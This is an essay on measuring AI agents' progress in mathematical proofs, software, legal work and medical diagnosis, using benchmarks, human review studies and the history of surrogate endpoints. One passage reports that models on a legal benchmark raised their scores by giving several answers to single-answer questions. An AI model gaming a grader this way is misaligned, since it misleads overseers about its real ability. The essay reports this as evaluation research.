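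### What finished proofs show about unfinished ones

AI models have since helped settle problems far harder than most of Erdős's. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes predict an infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

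Between these two announcements, in October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams. Mathematicians now call that event "The Drop".

These results make it hard to maintain that AI tools can solve only easier problems. A proof of 17 million lines also has to rest on many intermediate results that a person or an agent kept and reused. But by Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We can't tell from the proof alone how much of the judgement about promising routes was his.

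Tao's point about measurement holds up better. A finished proof leaves out the routes that looked promising and failed, so it can't show whether a model could tell good routes from bad ones while searching. To judge that, a researcher would need forecasts the model made during its searches, including the failed ones. The Fermat run has some of these forecasts, and they were unreliable even though the model had a known proof to guide it.

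People also had trouble judging how close a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium Prize problem (the Riemann hypothesis is one) by the end of 2026. Their forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but they could see no sign beforehand that a proof was weeks or months away.

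Lean avoids the measurement problem, without solving it, by replacing one large question about progress with thousands of small yes-or-no questions. This works well once somebody has found the right way to divide up the mathematical problem, but on an open problem, finding it may be most of the difficulty.

### What software tests check

Software has no equivalent of a complete proof for most purposes, but it offers checks at almost every stage. An agent adding discount codes to an online shop could use these:

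| Check | What passing shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, while writing | The pieces of code fit together | The discount may be wrong |
| Unit test, on one function | 10% off £50 gives £45 | The payment page may ignore the discount |
| Integration test, on connected parts | The customer's card is charged £45 | Two codes together may make the price negative |
| Regression tests, before release | Tested older features still work | Untested features may have broken |
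| Monitoring, after release | Real orders go through | The code may be very hard to change next year |

Each check finds faults that the one before it would miss, and most take seconds or minutes. Passing the first three gives an agent good evidence that the central feature works, but very little about anything the shop's owner forgot to mention.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that some tests in widely used coding benchmarks were too strict. Programmers had written them to validate one specific change, so a different valid solution to the same problem could fail. Test scores may therefore understate an agent's progress as well as overstate it.

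### Comparing tests with human review

METR has measured part of what tests miss by having people review code that tests had also graded. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that would grade its work. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time.

The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts in detail, one per task. None was ready for the project to use, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

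METR also estimated how long a person would need to finish each attempt, which is more informative about partial progress than either verdict. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The original programmers took 1.3 hours per task on average. By this rough measure, the attempts that the tests scored 1 left about a third of the work to do, and those scored 0 left about three fifths.

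These times are guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and the passing group is tiny. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, which a small company's internal tool might not need to meet.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of those. METR used that 68% rate as the baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

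Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic grading. Some rejections were for style, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0% to 100%. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%, though the maintainers would have accepted only 68%. Much of their disagreement with the earlier decisions was therefore about final details. But fussiness over those details can't explain the whole gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments, because the models still scored only about half as high as on the tests when METR counted any change rated above 80% as a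 success.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after criticism. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable work, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better, but maintainers would still require things that these tests don't check.

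### What made the easy parts easy

Proving a stated theorem in Lean and making a program pass its tests share four useful features. Work in other fields may have only some of them.

Checking a single proof or running a test usually takes seconds or minutes, so an agent can find a wrong step and correct a poor guess about its progress before it has built much on that step.

**Retrying does little harm.** Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis used computing time and harmed nobody. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its attempts can still be very useful if it can make a thousand of them, but only if the check is accurate. Twenty of those attempts would be right and 980 wrong. A judge that approves every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would approve 69, including 49 wrong ones. Checking with Lean would remove nearly all of those 49.

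Progress is easier to judge when parts of the work can be checked separately. In the Fermat run, thousands of proofs could go ahead at once because each depended only on the exact statements it built on. A clumsy proof of one theorem couldn't weaken another. Programs can also be checked in parts, but less reliably, because two functions can each pass their own tests and still fail when they run together.

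Mathematicians may dislike a Lean proof, but they rarely dispute whether the kernel accepts it. Software has a weaker version of this shared standard. Everyone can agree that a test passed, but the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes shows that capable maintainers often differ over what is good enough.

### Where the quick checks run out

Choosing a problem comes before any of these checks. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, describes asking Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Abramov, a programmer with little mathematical training, then spent a month of free time on a Lean proof. It passed the mechanical checks, and a few people who knew the field thought it stated the problem correctly. Neither the checks nor their opinions could show whether another problem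 would have been a better use of the month. Personal appeal was a good reason for Abramov to choose a problem, but a research institute would need a different one.

Designing a system that must last has slow feedback too. The Fermat proof is an unusually clear example because every theorem in it is correct. When the team updated it to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. About two in five of the theorem statements in the files repeated a statement from another file word for word. Anthropic quotes Claude's own assessment that these faults, and the lack of readable explanations, would keep the proof out of Mathlib, the shared library that other mathematicians build on.

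The kernel gives the same result for this collection of files as for a well-organised library. The difference appears when somebody has to change, reuse or understand the files. By then, trying a new design takes a lot of work, because it means rewriting much of what depends on the old one. Checking the parts separately doesn't reveal the weakness, which is in how they fit together.

Judging whether a result matters can take longest. Alpöge's proof settled that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but its importance to other mathematics depends on which new ideas it contains. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. People may need a long time to find out whether those pages contain a method they can use elsewhere.

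A good idea can even look like a step backwards. Tao's example is Copernicus's Sun-centred model of the planets, which predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. A judge who scored theories by accuracy would have preferred Ptolemy's until Kepler replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses. A bad idea can also look like progress. Johann Bode's rule for the distances between planets fitted Uranus and then Ceres when they were discovered, but it didn't fit Neptune. Tao concludes that a result's fruitfulness depends partly on what people do with it later, so nobody can grade it fully when it appears.

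Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave Patel a longer example in *Grant Sanderson*. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for a formula to solve equations of degree five. He noticed that the known formulas for lower degrees were connected with symmetry. For instance, the expression ab + cd takes only three different values however you swap its four letters, which helps turn an equation of degree four into one of degree three. Lagrange couldn't find an expression that did the same for degree five.

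Lagrange had failed if the standard was finding a general formula. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists, and Évariste Galois developed the idea of symmetry much further. Reviewers had some reason to reject Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Roughly twenty years later, Joseph Liouville saw value in them, and about twenty years after that, Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory, the general study of symmetry. Physicists later used group theory to predict the existence of quarks.

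So for about a century, even expert judges had no reliable way to confirm that Lagrange had made progress. Sanderson suggests that a model might one day earn credit for explaining more with fewer or simpler concepts, though he thinks this would be hard to measure. He doubts that a benchmark could show whether a model has proposed a good conjecture. He expects the evidence to come from mathematicians who find that talking to a model helped them decide what to work on.

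## Why is unfinished legal work harder to judge?

Lawyers on a long case write a memo, a court filing, a letter to the other side or something similar almost every week. A colleague can form an opinion of it the same day, but it may not be clear whether it helped the client until the opponent responds, a judge rules or a new document turns up. Most disputes settle before anyone rules on the main argument.

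### A dispute over two trailers

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on US law, includes a sample question that could begin such a dispute. A Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought them and leased them to the haulage company for 60 months at $2,200 a month per trailer. After four months the compressors failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair them but soon went bankrupt, and the haulage company stopped paying rent. The agent has to work out whether the haulage company may stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

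The answer to both is no. Under Virginia law, a business that leases goods in this way generally has to keep paying once it has accepted them, even if they break.

Suppose the finance company sues. If the haulier has paid for six months, the claim is for the remaining 54 payments of $4,400, or $237,600, ignoring interest and whatever the finance company could earn from the trailers. The haulier's lawyer gives an AI agent much of the work.

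| Stage | Intermediate product | Who can judge it | When its worth becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interview | Notes on the facts and the client's aim | The client, in part | When documents or witnesses contradict them |
| Research | Memo on the law | Another lawyer | Partly within hours, fully if a court rules |
| Pleadings | Formal answer to the claim | The opponent, then the judge | Weeks or months later |
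| Disclosure (discovery in the US) | Documents found and exchanged | Both sides' lawyers | When one of them changes the case, if any does |
| Motions | Written argument asking for a ruling | The judge | When the judge rules, perhaps months later |
| Settlement or trial | Agreement or verdict | The client, or a judge or jury | Often never |

Mistakes can enter the work as early as the interview. The haulier's owner might say that the finance company "sold us bad trailers" when the company never sold them the trailers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers often describe their problems through popular misconceptions, and that a model may accept the mistaken premise and build on it. An agent that does this can write an otherwise excellent memo that depends on a false premise.

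An opponent can also remove a legal advantage within a week of learning about it, whereas a lemma that Lean has checked stays proved. For example, the haulier could argue in its answer to the claim that the finance company hasn't proved that anyone accepted the trailers. A reviewer might call this the best point in the document, but the finance company could then file a signed delivery receipt and make the point worthless.

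Other facts come out late. Eight months in, disclosure produces an email showing that the finance company's salesman picked the trailer model. The rule about paying regardless protects a finance company that did not select the goods, so a nearly hopeless defence becomes arguable. The original memo was correct on the facts its author had, but its advice is now wrong.

By this time the haulier's goal may have changed. If it needs ten more trailers and hopes the same finance company will pay for them, a quick, friendly settlement could be worth more than winning. The haulier's lawyers may also disagree about whether to ask the judge for an early ruling, which could end the case cheaply but would show the opponent their argument before trial.

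The law varies by state and changes over time. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Vals AI test, therefore attaches a date to any question whose answer might change. Across 13 models, agents gave fully correct answers to 28.7% of the questions about whether a rule was still in force, close to their overall rate. They did worse on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, answering 20.4% fully correctly, compared with 29.9% of the other questions.

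Errors in early legal tasks also spread to later ones. *JurisBench* (2026) found that this made leading models do markedly worse when they had to take a case through a whole sequence of tasks. Some tests now simulate much of a dispute. J1-EVAL, used in *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026), has scenarios that include consultation, drafting a complaint, drafting a defence and a civil hearing, with simulated clients and other participants. A simulated opponent can react, but how realistically depends on its design.

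### A settlement is weak evidence

Suppose the haulier settles for $150,000. To judge that result, somebody has to compare it with what would probably have happened at trial:

expected cost of trial = chance of losing × $237,600 + legal costs

With legal costs of $40,000 and a 90% chance of losing, a trial would cost the haulier about $254,000 on average, so the settlement saves $104,000. If the salesman's email reduces the chance of losing to 40%, a trial would cost about $135,000 on average, and the haulier has overpaid by $15,000. Whether the settlement is a success or a mistake therefore depends on the chance of losing, which nobody will ever observe. The settlement amount also depends on things unrelated to the lawyer's work, such as how badly the finance company needs cash.

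A verdict is firmer evidence, but one case still reveals little about the quality of the work. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks court filings with AI errors, says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. If one agent's work would win 60% of comparable trials and another's 50%, a researcher would need nearly 400 trials per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

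*A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* bases its research tasks on real disputes and their resolutions. It proposes ten criteria for a good legal answer, including factual accuracy, reasoning and citation support, so a grader doesn't have to infer the work's quality from who won.

### A memo that scores 95%

After the email turns up, the lawyer asks the agent for a memo on the new defence. The rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. The agent gets the parties, dates and sums right, finds the relevant clause, explains the statute and meets 19 of the criteria. The last one requires that every case the memo relies on is still good law. To argue that a salesman's choice counts as the company's, the agent cites only one case, which a higher court has since overruled.

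The memo scores 95%, and the lawyer can't use it. Adding up the criteria assumes each is valuable on its own, but most of the 19 the memo meets are valuable only because they support an argument, and that argument has lost its basis. The score also doesn't show how much work is left. Fixing the memo takes half an hour if another case makes the same point, but if none does, the haulier may have no defence.

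Changing the weights doesn't help much. Drozdov and colleagues give each criterion one, two or three points. If the failed criterion is worth three and the others one each, the memo still scores 19/22, or 86%. The score would fall below 50% only if the failed criterion outweighed the other 19 combined.

Penalties have the same weakness. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, lets experts subtract up to ten points for a "critically detrimental" fault. An answer that earned all 90 available points but lost ten for one such fault would still score 80/90, or 89%.

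Requirements-first scoring, which withholds all credit until the work meets the critical criteria, would correctly give this memo zero. Many tests of legal work go further and count a task as done only if it meets every criterion. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend this rule with the example of a report for a company about to buy another. They argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to send the report, but like any pass-or-fail grade, it is a poor measure of progress.

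### Faults that can and can't be repaired

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on when someone finds it. If the lawyer spots the overruled case before filing, she loses an afternoon. If she spots it after filing, she has to write an embarrassing letter to the judge. Once the judge has rejected the defence and the time for appeal has passed, finding a better case probably won't help.

A party can lose a case immediately by missing a deadline. A defendant in an American civil case typically has about three weeks to answer the claim. If the defendant misses that date, the court can enter a default judgment against it without ruling on its arguments. Judges sometimes reopen such cases, but they don't have to.

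The trailer dispute also involves a deadline that nobody asked about, for filing the haulier's warranty claim against the bankrupt manufacturer. Creditors who file late are usually paid only after those who filed on time, which often means they get nothing. An agent could answer both of the original questions perfectly and still miss this deadline, so a supervisor should track deadlines separately from any score for the work.

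### Invented citations

Court records contain many examples of legal work that looked finished but wasn't. Language models can produce citations in perfect legal form to decisions that don't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of this general kind, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because looking up the authority confirms that it exists.

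Experienced reviewers miss these faults too. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors in an emergency motion. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the firm's lawyers hadn't followed its policies on AI use and that a second review also failed. Opposing lawyers found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Opponents have good reason to check a firm's work, but they can do so only after it has been filed.

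Sullivan & Cromwell was able to admit its errors and correct the record, but another New York lawyer's filings harmed his client. In June 2025 he filed a brief that Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* described as "peppered with false citations". He kept filing unchecked AI-generated work despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against the client, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

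Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models produce fewer false citations. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and looked up every case cited. About 25% of citations were false in the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.2% in the best GPT-4o release, but the rate rose again to 6.6% in GPT-5.1. Those models have since been replaced, so the figures don't describe current ones, but they show that a newer model doesn't necessarily cite more accurately.

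AI can help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old court briefs, and GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of them. It caught only about half of the wrong page references, and its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Some failures happened because the tools couldn't reach commercial legal databases.

Demir tested a related weakness by asking models which of several holdings (the legal conclusions of earlier cases) belonged in a passage from a court opinion, with the option to answer that none did. When Demir removed the right holding, six language models still picked one of the others 38–86% of the time. They ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made the problem worse. Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding 30% of the time when the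 right one was missing, but it also rejected every option for 26% of the passages that did have a right answer.

### Tests on long legal tasks

The best recent tests use rubrics by practising lawyers. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built *APEX-Agents* by having professionals act out client projects for five to ten days, then write tasks based on the resulting files. The experts estimated that each of the 160 corporate-law tasks would take a lawyer about 2.4 hours. For *Legal Research Bench*, 15 lawyers with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Harvey, which sells legal AI, built its benchmark from matters that practising lawyers had handled, and the instructions for its tasks average only fifty words.

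The table compares partial-credit results with full-pass results. The last column gives the results for one model, GPT-6 Astra, on all three tests.

| Test | Criteria per task | Leading agent's partial-credit score | Same agent, tasks fully passed | GPT-6 Astra, tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | about 5 | 88.9% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Legal Research Bench | about 9 | 85.4% | 42.9% | 39.4% |
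| Harvey's benchmark | about 60 | 96.3% | 27.1% | 7.1% |

The corporate-law figures come from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*. The Harvey figures come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which reran the benchmark in November with Gemini 4 Argon in the lead. The middle row gives both scores for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper. Vals AI reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the best full-pass rate to 55.8% by November.

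The last column doesn't show that a model can do most legal work, or that it can do hardly any, because the tasks, harnesses and rubric lengths differ. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently, will meet all 60 only about 10% of the time. Argon does better than that, presumably because its failures cluster in certain tasks.

Long rubrics also magnify grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a flawless memo graded on 60 criteria has a 45% chance of failing at least one. A criterion that no agent can meet makes the whole task impossible. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 such criteria from its 120 private test tasks.

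The unmet criteria usually aren't trivial, though. Drozdov and colleagues found that about 41% of failed answers missed at least one of the highest-weighted requirements. Many of the rest lacked a particular statute, rule or controlling case. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion but cited a source that was invalid or didn't match the authority claimed.

Agents can also exploit a rubric that checks only whether the right answer appears. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, July 2026) reports that models raised their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The update clarified the tasks and added a judge trained to reject such responses. Giving several answers is harder to penalise in litigation, where arguing in the alternative is normal. The haulier can properly argue that it never accepted the trailers and that,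 if it did, the finance company had selected them. A grader has to distinguish this kind of argument from a refusal to commit to an answer.

GDPval covers 44 occupations and emphasizes the quality of the finished product, whereas APEX-Agents requires strict completion (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026). Both grade what an agent hands in at the end, so neither directly tests whether someone could have predicted the result halfway through.

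### How far lawyers agree

Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers grade the same 341 criteria across 45 answers. Agreement was 83.4% on single criteria and 87.9% on whether a whole answer passed. The second figure can be higher because two lawyers may disagree about which requirement an answer missed and still agree that it failed. GPT-5.4 graded the full test, and its grades matched the lawyers' majority about as well as the lawyers' grades matched each other.

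In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 law and finance tasks, their agreement was 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two numbers are on different scales, but they suggest that experts can agree on what an answer should contain and still disagree about whether a given answer contains it.

These figures probably overstate how often lawyers agree about a live case, because Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions objective enough for lawyers to agree on the answer. They left out strategy, client advice, negotiation, and drafting choices with no single right answer. The haulier's decision to settle involves the first three.

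### The parts that can be checked

Much legal work is easier to judge than a defence strategy. For example, whether one party can cancel a contract after a change of ownership depends mostly on the contract's text. Demir lists several public datasets of such questions, with answers that graders can check against the source. One of them, CUAD, marks the clauses that lawyers look for in contract review.

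Lawyers can also estimate how complete a document search is. Suppose the agent goes through 100,000 files and marks 5,000 as relevant. The lawyer reads a random 1,000 of the other 95,000 and finds three that the agent should have marked. The agent has therefore missed about 285, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 830. This estimate is evidence of progress before the trial, but it doesn't show whether the missed files include the salesman's email, which matters more than all the other files together.

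People also make mistakes, so AI tools should be compared with people rather than with perfection. An October 2025 study by Vals AI found that AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on research questions, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Rubrics may also capture much of what matters in such work. For *Legal Research Bench*, lawyers chose criteria that they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a correct answer, and their high agreement on whole answers supports that choice.

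Partial credit can also be informative if a lawyer will finish the work. A memo that meets 96% of its criteria may save her a day, and she can correct a wrong figure when she sees it. A missing risk is harder to fix because nothing in the memo points to it. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), which presents Harvey's first results from May 2026, reports that agents that checked a draft and then changed it fully passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. This is only a correlation, but the difference is notable because the best model fully passed 7.1% of tasks.

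## Why is progress hard to judge in medical work?

Doctors can often see within days whether a patient is improving, but they may never learn whether the treatment was the reason. The wait for a clear answer depends on the kind of work. A diagnosis usually becomes clear within hours to weeks. With a long illness, it takes months or years to learn whether a treatment helps people live longer or feel better. A company may wait a decade to learn whether a new drug is good enough to sell. The longer the wait, the more people depend on early signs, and some of these have been badly misleading.

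### How a doctor narrows down a diagnosis

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has been short of breath for a week. Her doctor thinks of three possible causes and gives each a rough probability. A blood test then shows a high level of a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The doctor multiplies the probability of each cause by the chance of that test result if the cause is right, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

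| Cause | Probability before | Chance of this result if it is the cause | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| Heart failure | 25% | 90% | 62% |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 15% | 50% | 21% |

The top diagnosis is now a different disease with a different treatment, but the doctor's confidence in it is 62%, about the same as the 60% for the previous top diagnosis. A measure of progress based on confidence in the top diagnosis would have missed how much the doctor has learned.

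The next test should be one that could change the treatment. Another test for heart strain might make the doctor more confident of heart failure, but a lung scan could find or rule out a clot. Suppose that treating a clot promptly lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, and that the scan does as much harm as a 0.1-point increase in that risk. The scan is worth doing whenever the chance of a clot is above 0.1/20, or 0.5%. If the chance is 21%, the doctor should clearly order the scan, even though heart failure is three times as likely. The doctor should stop testing when no remaining test could improve the treatment enough to justify its risk, cost and delay.

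Premature closure is the error of accepting a diagnosis before ruling out the serious alternatives. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) studied 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that this was the most common mistake in reasoning. Doctors can easily miss it because a patient may improve for a while on the wrong treatment.

M3 Global Research, summarising recent studies, reports that AI models also settle on a diagnosis too early when the evidence is uncertain. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard in which models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible causes. Leaving a clot off that list does little harm in a test that supplies the scan result later anyway, but with a real patient it might mean that nobody orders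 the scan.

### Microsoft's stepwise test

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents a study of a system that has to gather its own evidence. The study appeared in *Science* in October, and an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each one starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system, or a physician given the same case, can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

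A second model has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A diagnosis in the right general category but with the wrong cause scores 3, which counts as wrong, so the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish it from a completely wrong diagnosis.

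The benchmark scores how a player reaches a diagnosis by adding up the cost of visits and medical tests. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the player asks, and ends when the player orders a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. A player who asks five questions, orders a $200 test, asks two more questions and then makes a diagnosis has spent $800. Scoring by cost discourages players from ordering every available test, but price is only a rough guide to the pain, danger and delay that a test causes.

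Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the roles, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

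凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C, and diagnosed scurvy.

In the published results, MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard cases right, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money solved 81% of the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

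The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of the hardest patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system's lead there is still large.

But a simulation leaves out much of what makes progress hard to judge. None of the 304 hard cases involves a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Simulated patients also don't get worse while they wait for a result. A doctor who isn't sure can send a patient home for a week and see what happens. This is often the cheapest test, but the simulation doesn't allow it. The simulated patient who drank hand sanitizer also admitted it when asked, which a real patient might not do.

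The next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians. The study will show how the system performs with real patients, but agreement with physicians is not evidence that patients do better.

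An earlier study from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School measured progress partway through a diagnosis. The researchers graded an OpenAI model on real emergency cases at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first point, when the least information was available, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. The model worked only from text, so it couldn't see how ill a patient looked.

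### Measures that stand in for the outcome

Suppose the scan finds no clot and the woman has heart failure. She and her doctor want to know whether treatment will help her live longer and feel better, but finding out may take years. In the meantime, the doctor can measure her weight, her heart rhythm and the hormone in her blood. When researchers use a measure in place of the outcome that matters, they call it a surrogate endpoint. It serves the same purpose as a milestone in an agent's work.

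In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate is valid. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it must also have no effect on the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict that outcome. The demanding part of his condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate and T is the real outcome. Once we know S, also knowing Z must not improve our prediction of T. In other words, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

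A surrogate can be correlated with the outcome and still not show whether a treatment helps. For example, suppose that 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of other patients. Without treatment, 80% of patients have frequent extra beats, so 8.8% of all patients die. A drug reduces the share with frequent extra beats from 80% to 10%. If the drug affects deaths only through the extra beats, the death rate falls to 4.6%. If it also adds six percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, the death rate rises to 10.6%. In both cases, the drug reduces extra beats by the same amount, and patients without frequent extra beats die less often than those with them.

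Researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for data on the real outcome, but they need those data to check the condition. A surrogate that works for one drug can also fail for another drug with a different side effect.

### The drugs that steadied the heart

Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s, and doctors noticed that many patients had extra beats from the heart's lower chambers. They thought these beats might lead to a lethal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated the extra beats for two decades without evidence that treatment helped. The drugs did suppress the beats, which served as a surrogate for the risk of a lethal rhythm. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which one dose of flecainide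 temporarily stopped all the extra beats in all 35 patients.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed could enter the main comparison, so everyone who received the drugs there had already reached the milestone. In that comparison, the researchers gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients and a placebo to 743.

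The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after patients had taken part for ten months on average. These were the deaths in the final count:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. In the trial's first report, which covered slightly fewer patients, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the risk of death or cardiac arrest from an irregular rhythm was 3.6 times as high. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which can stop extra beats but can also start a lethal rhythm in a heart scarred by a heart attack.

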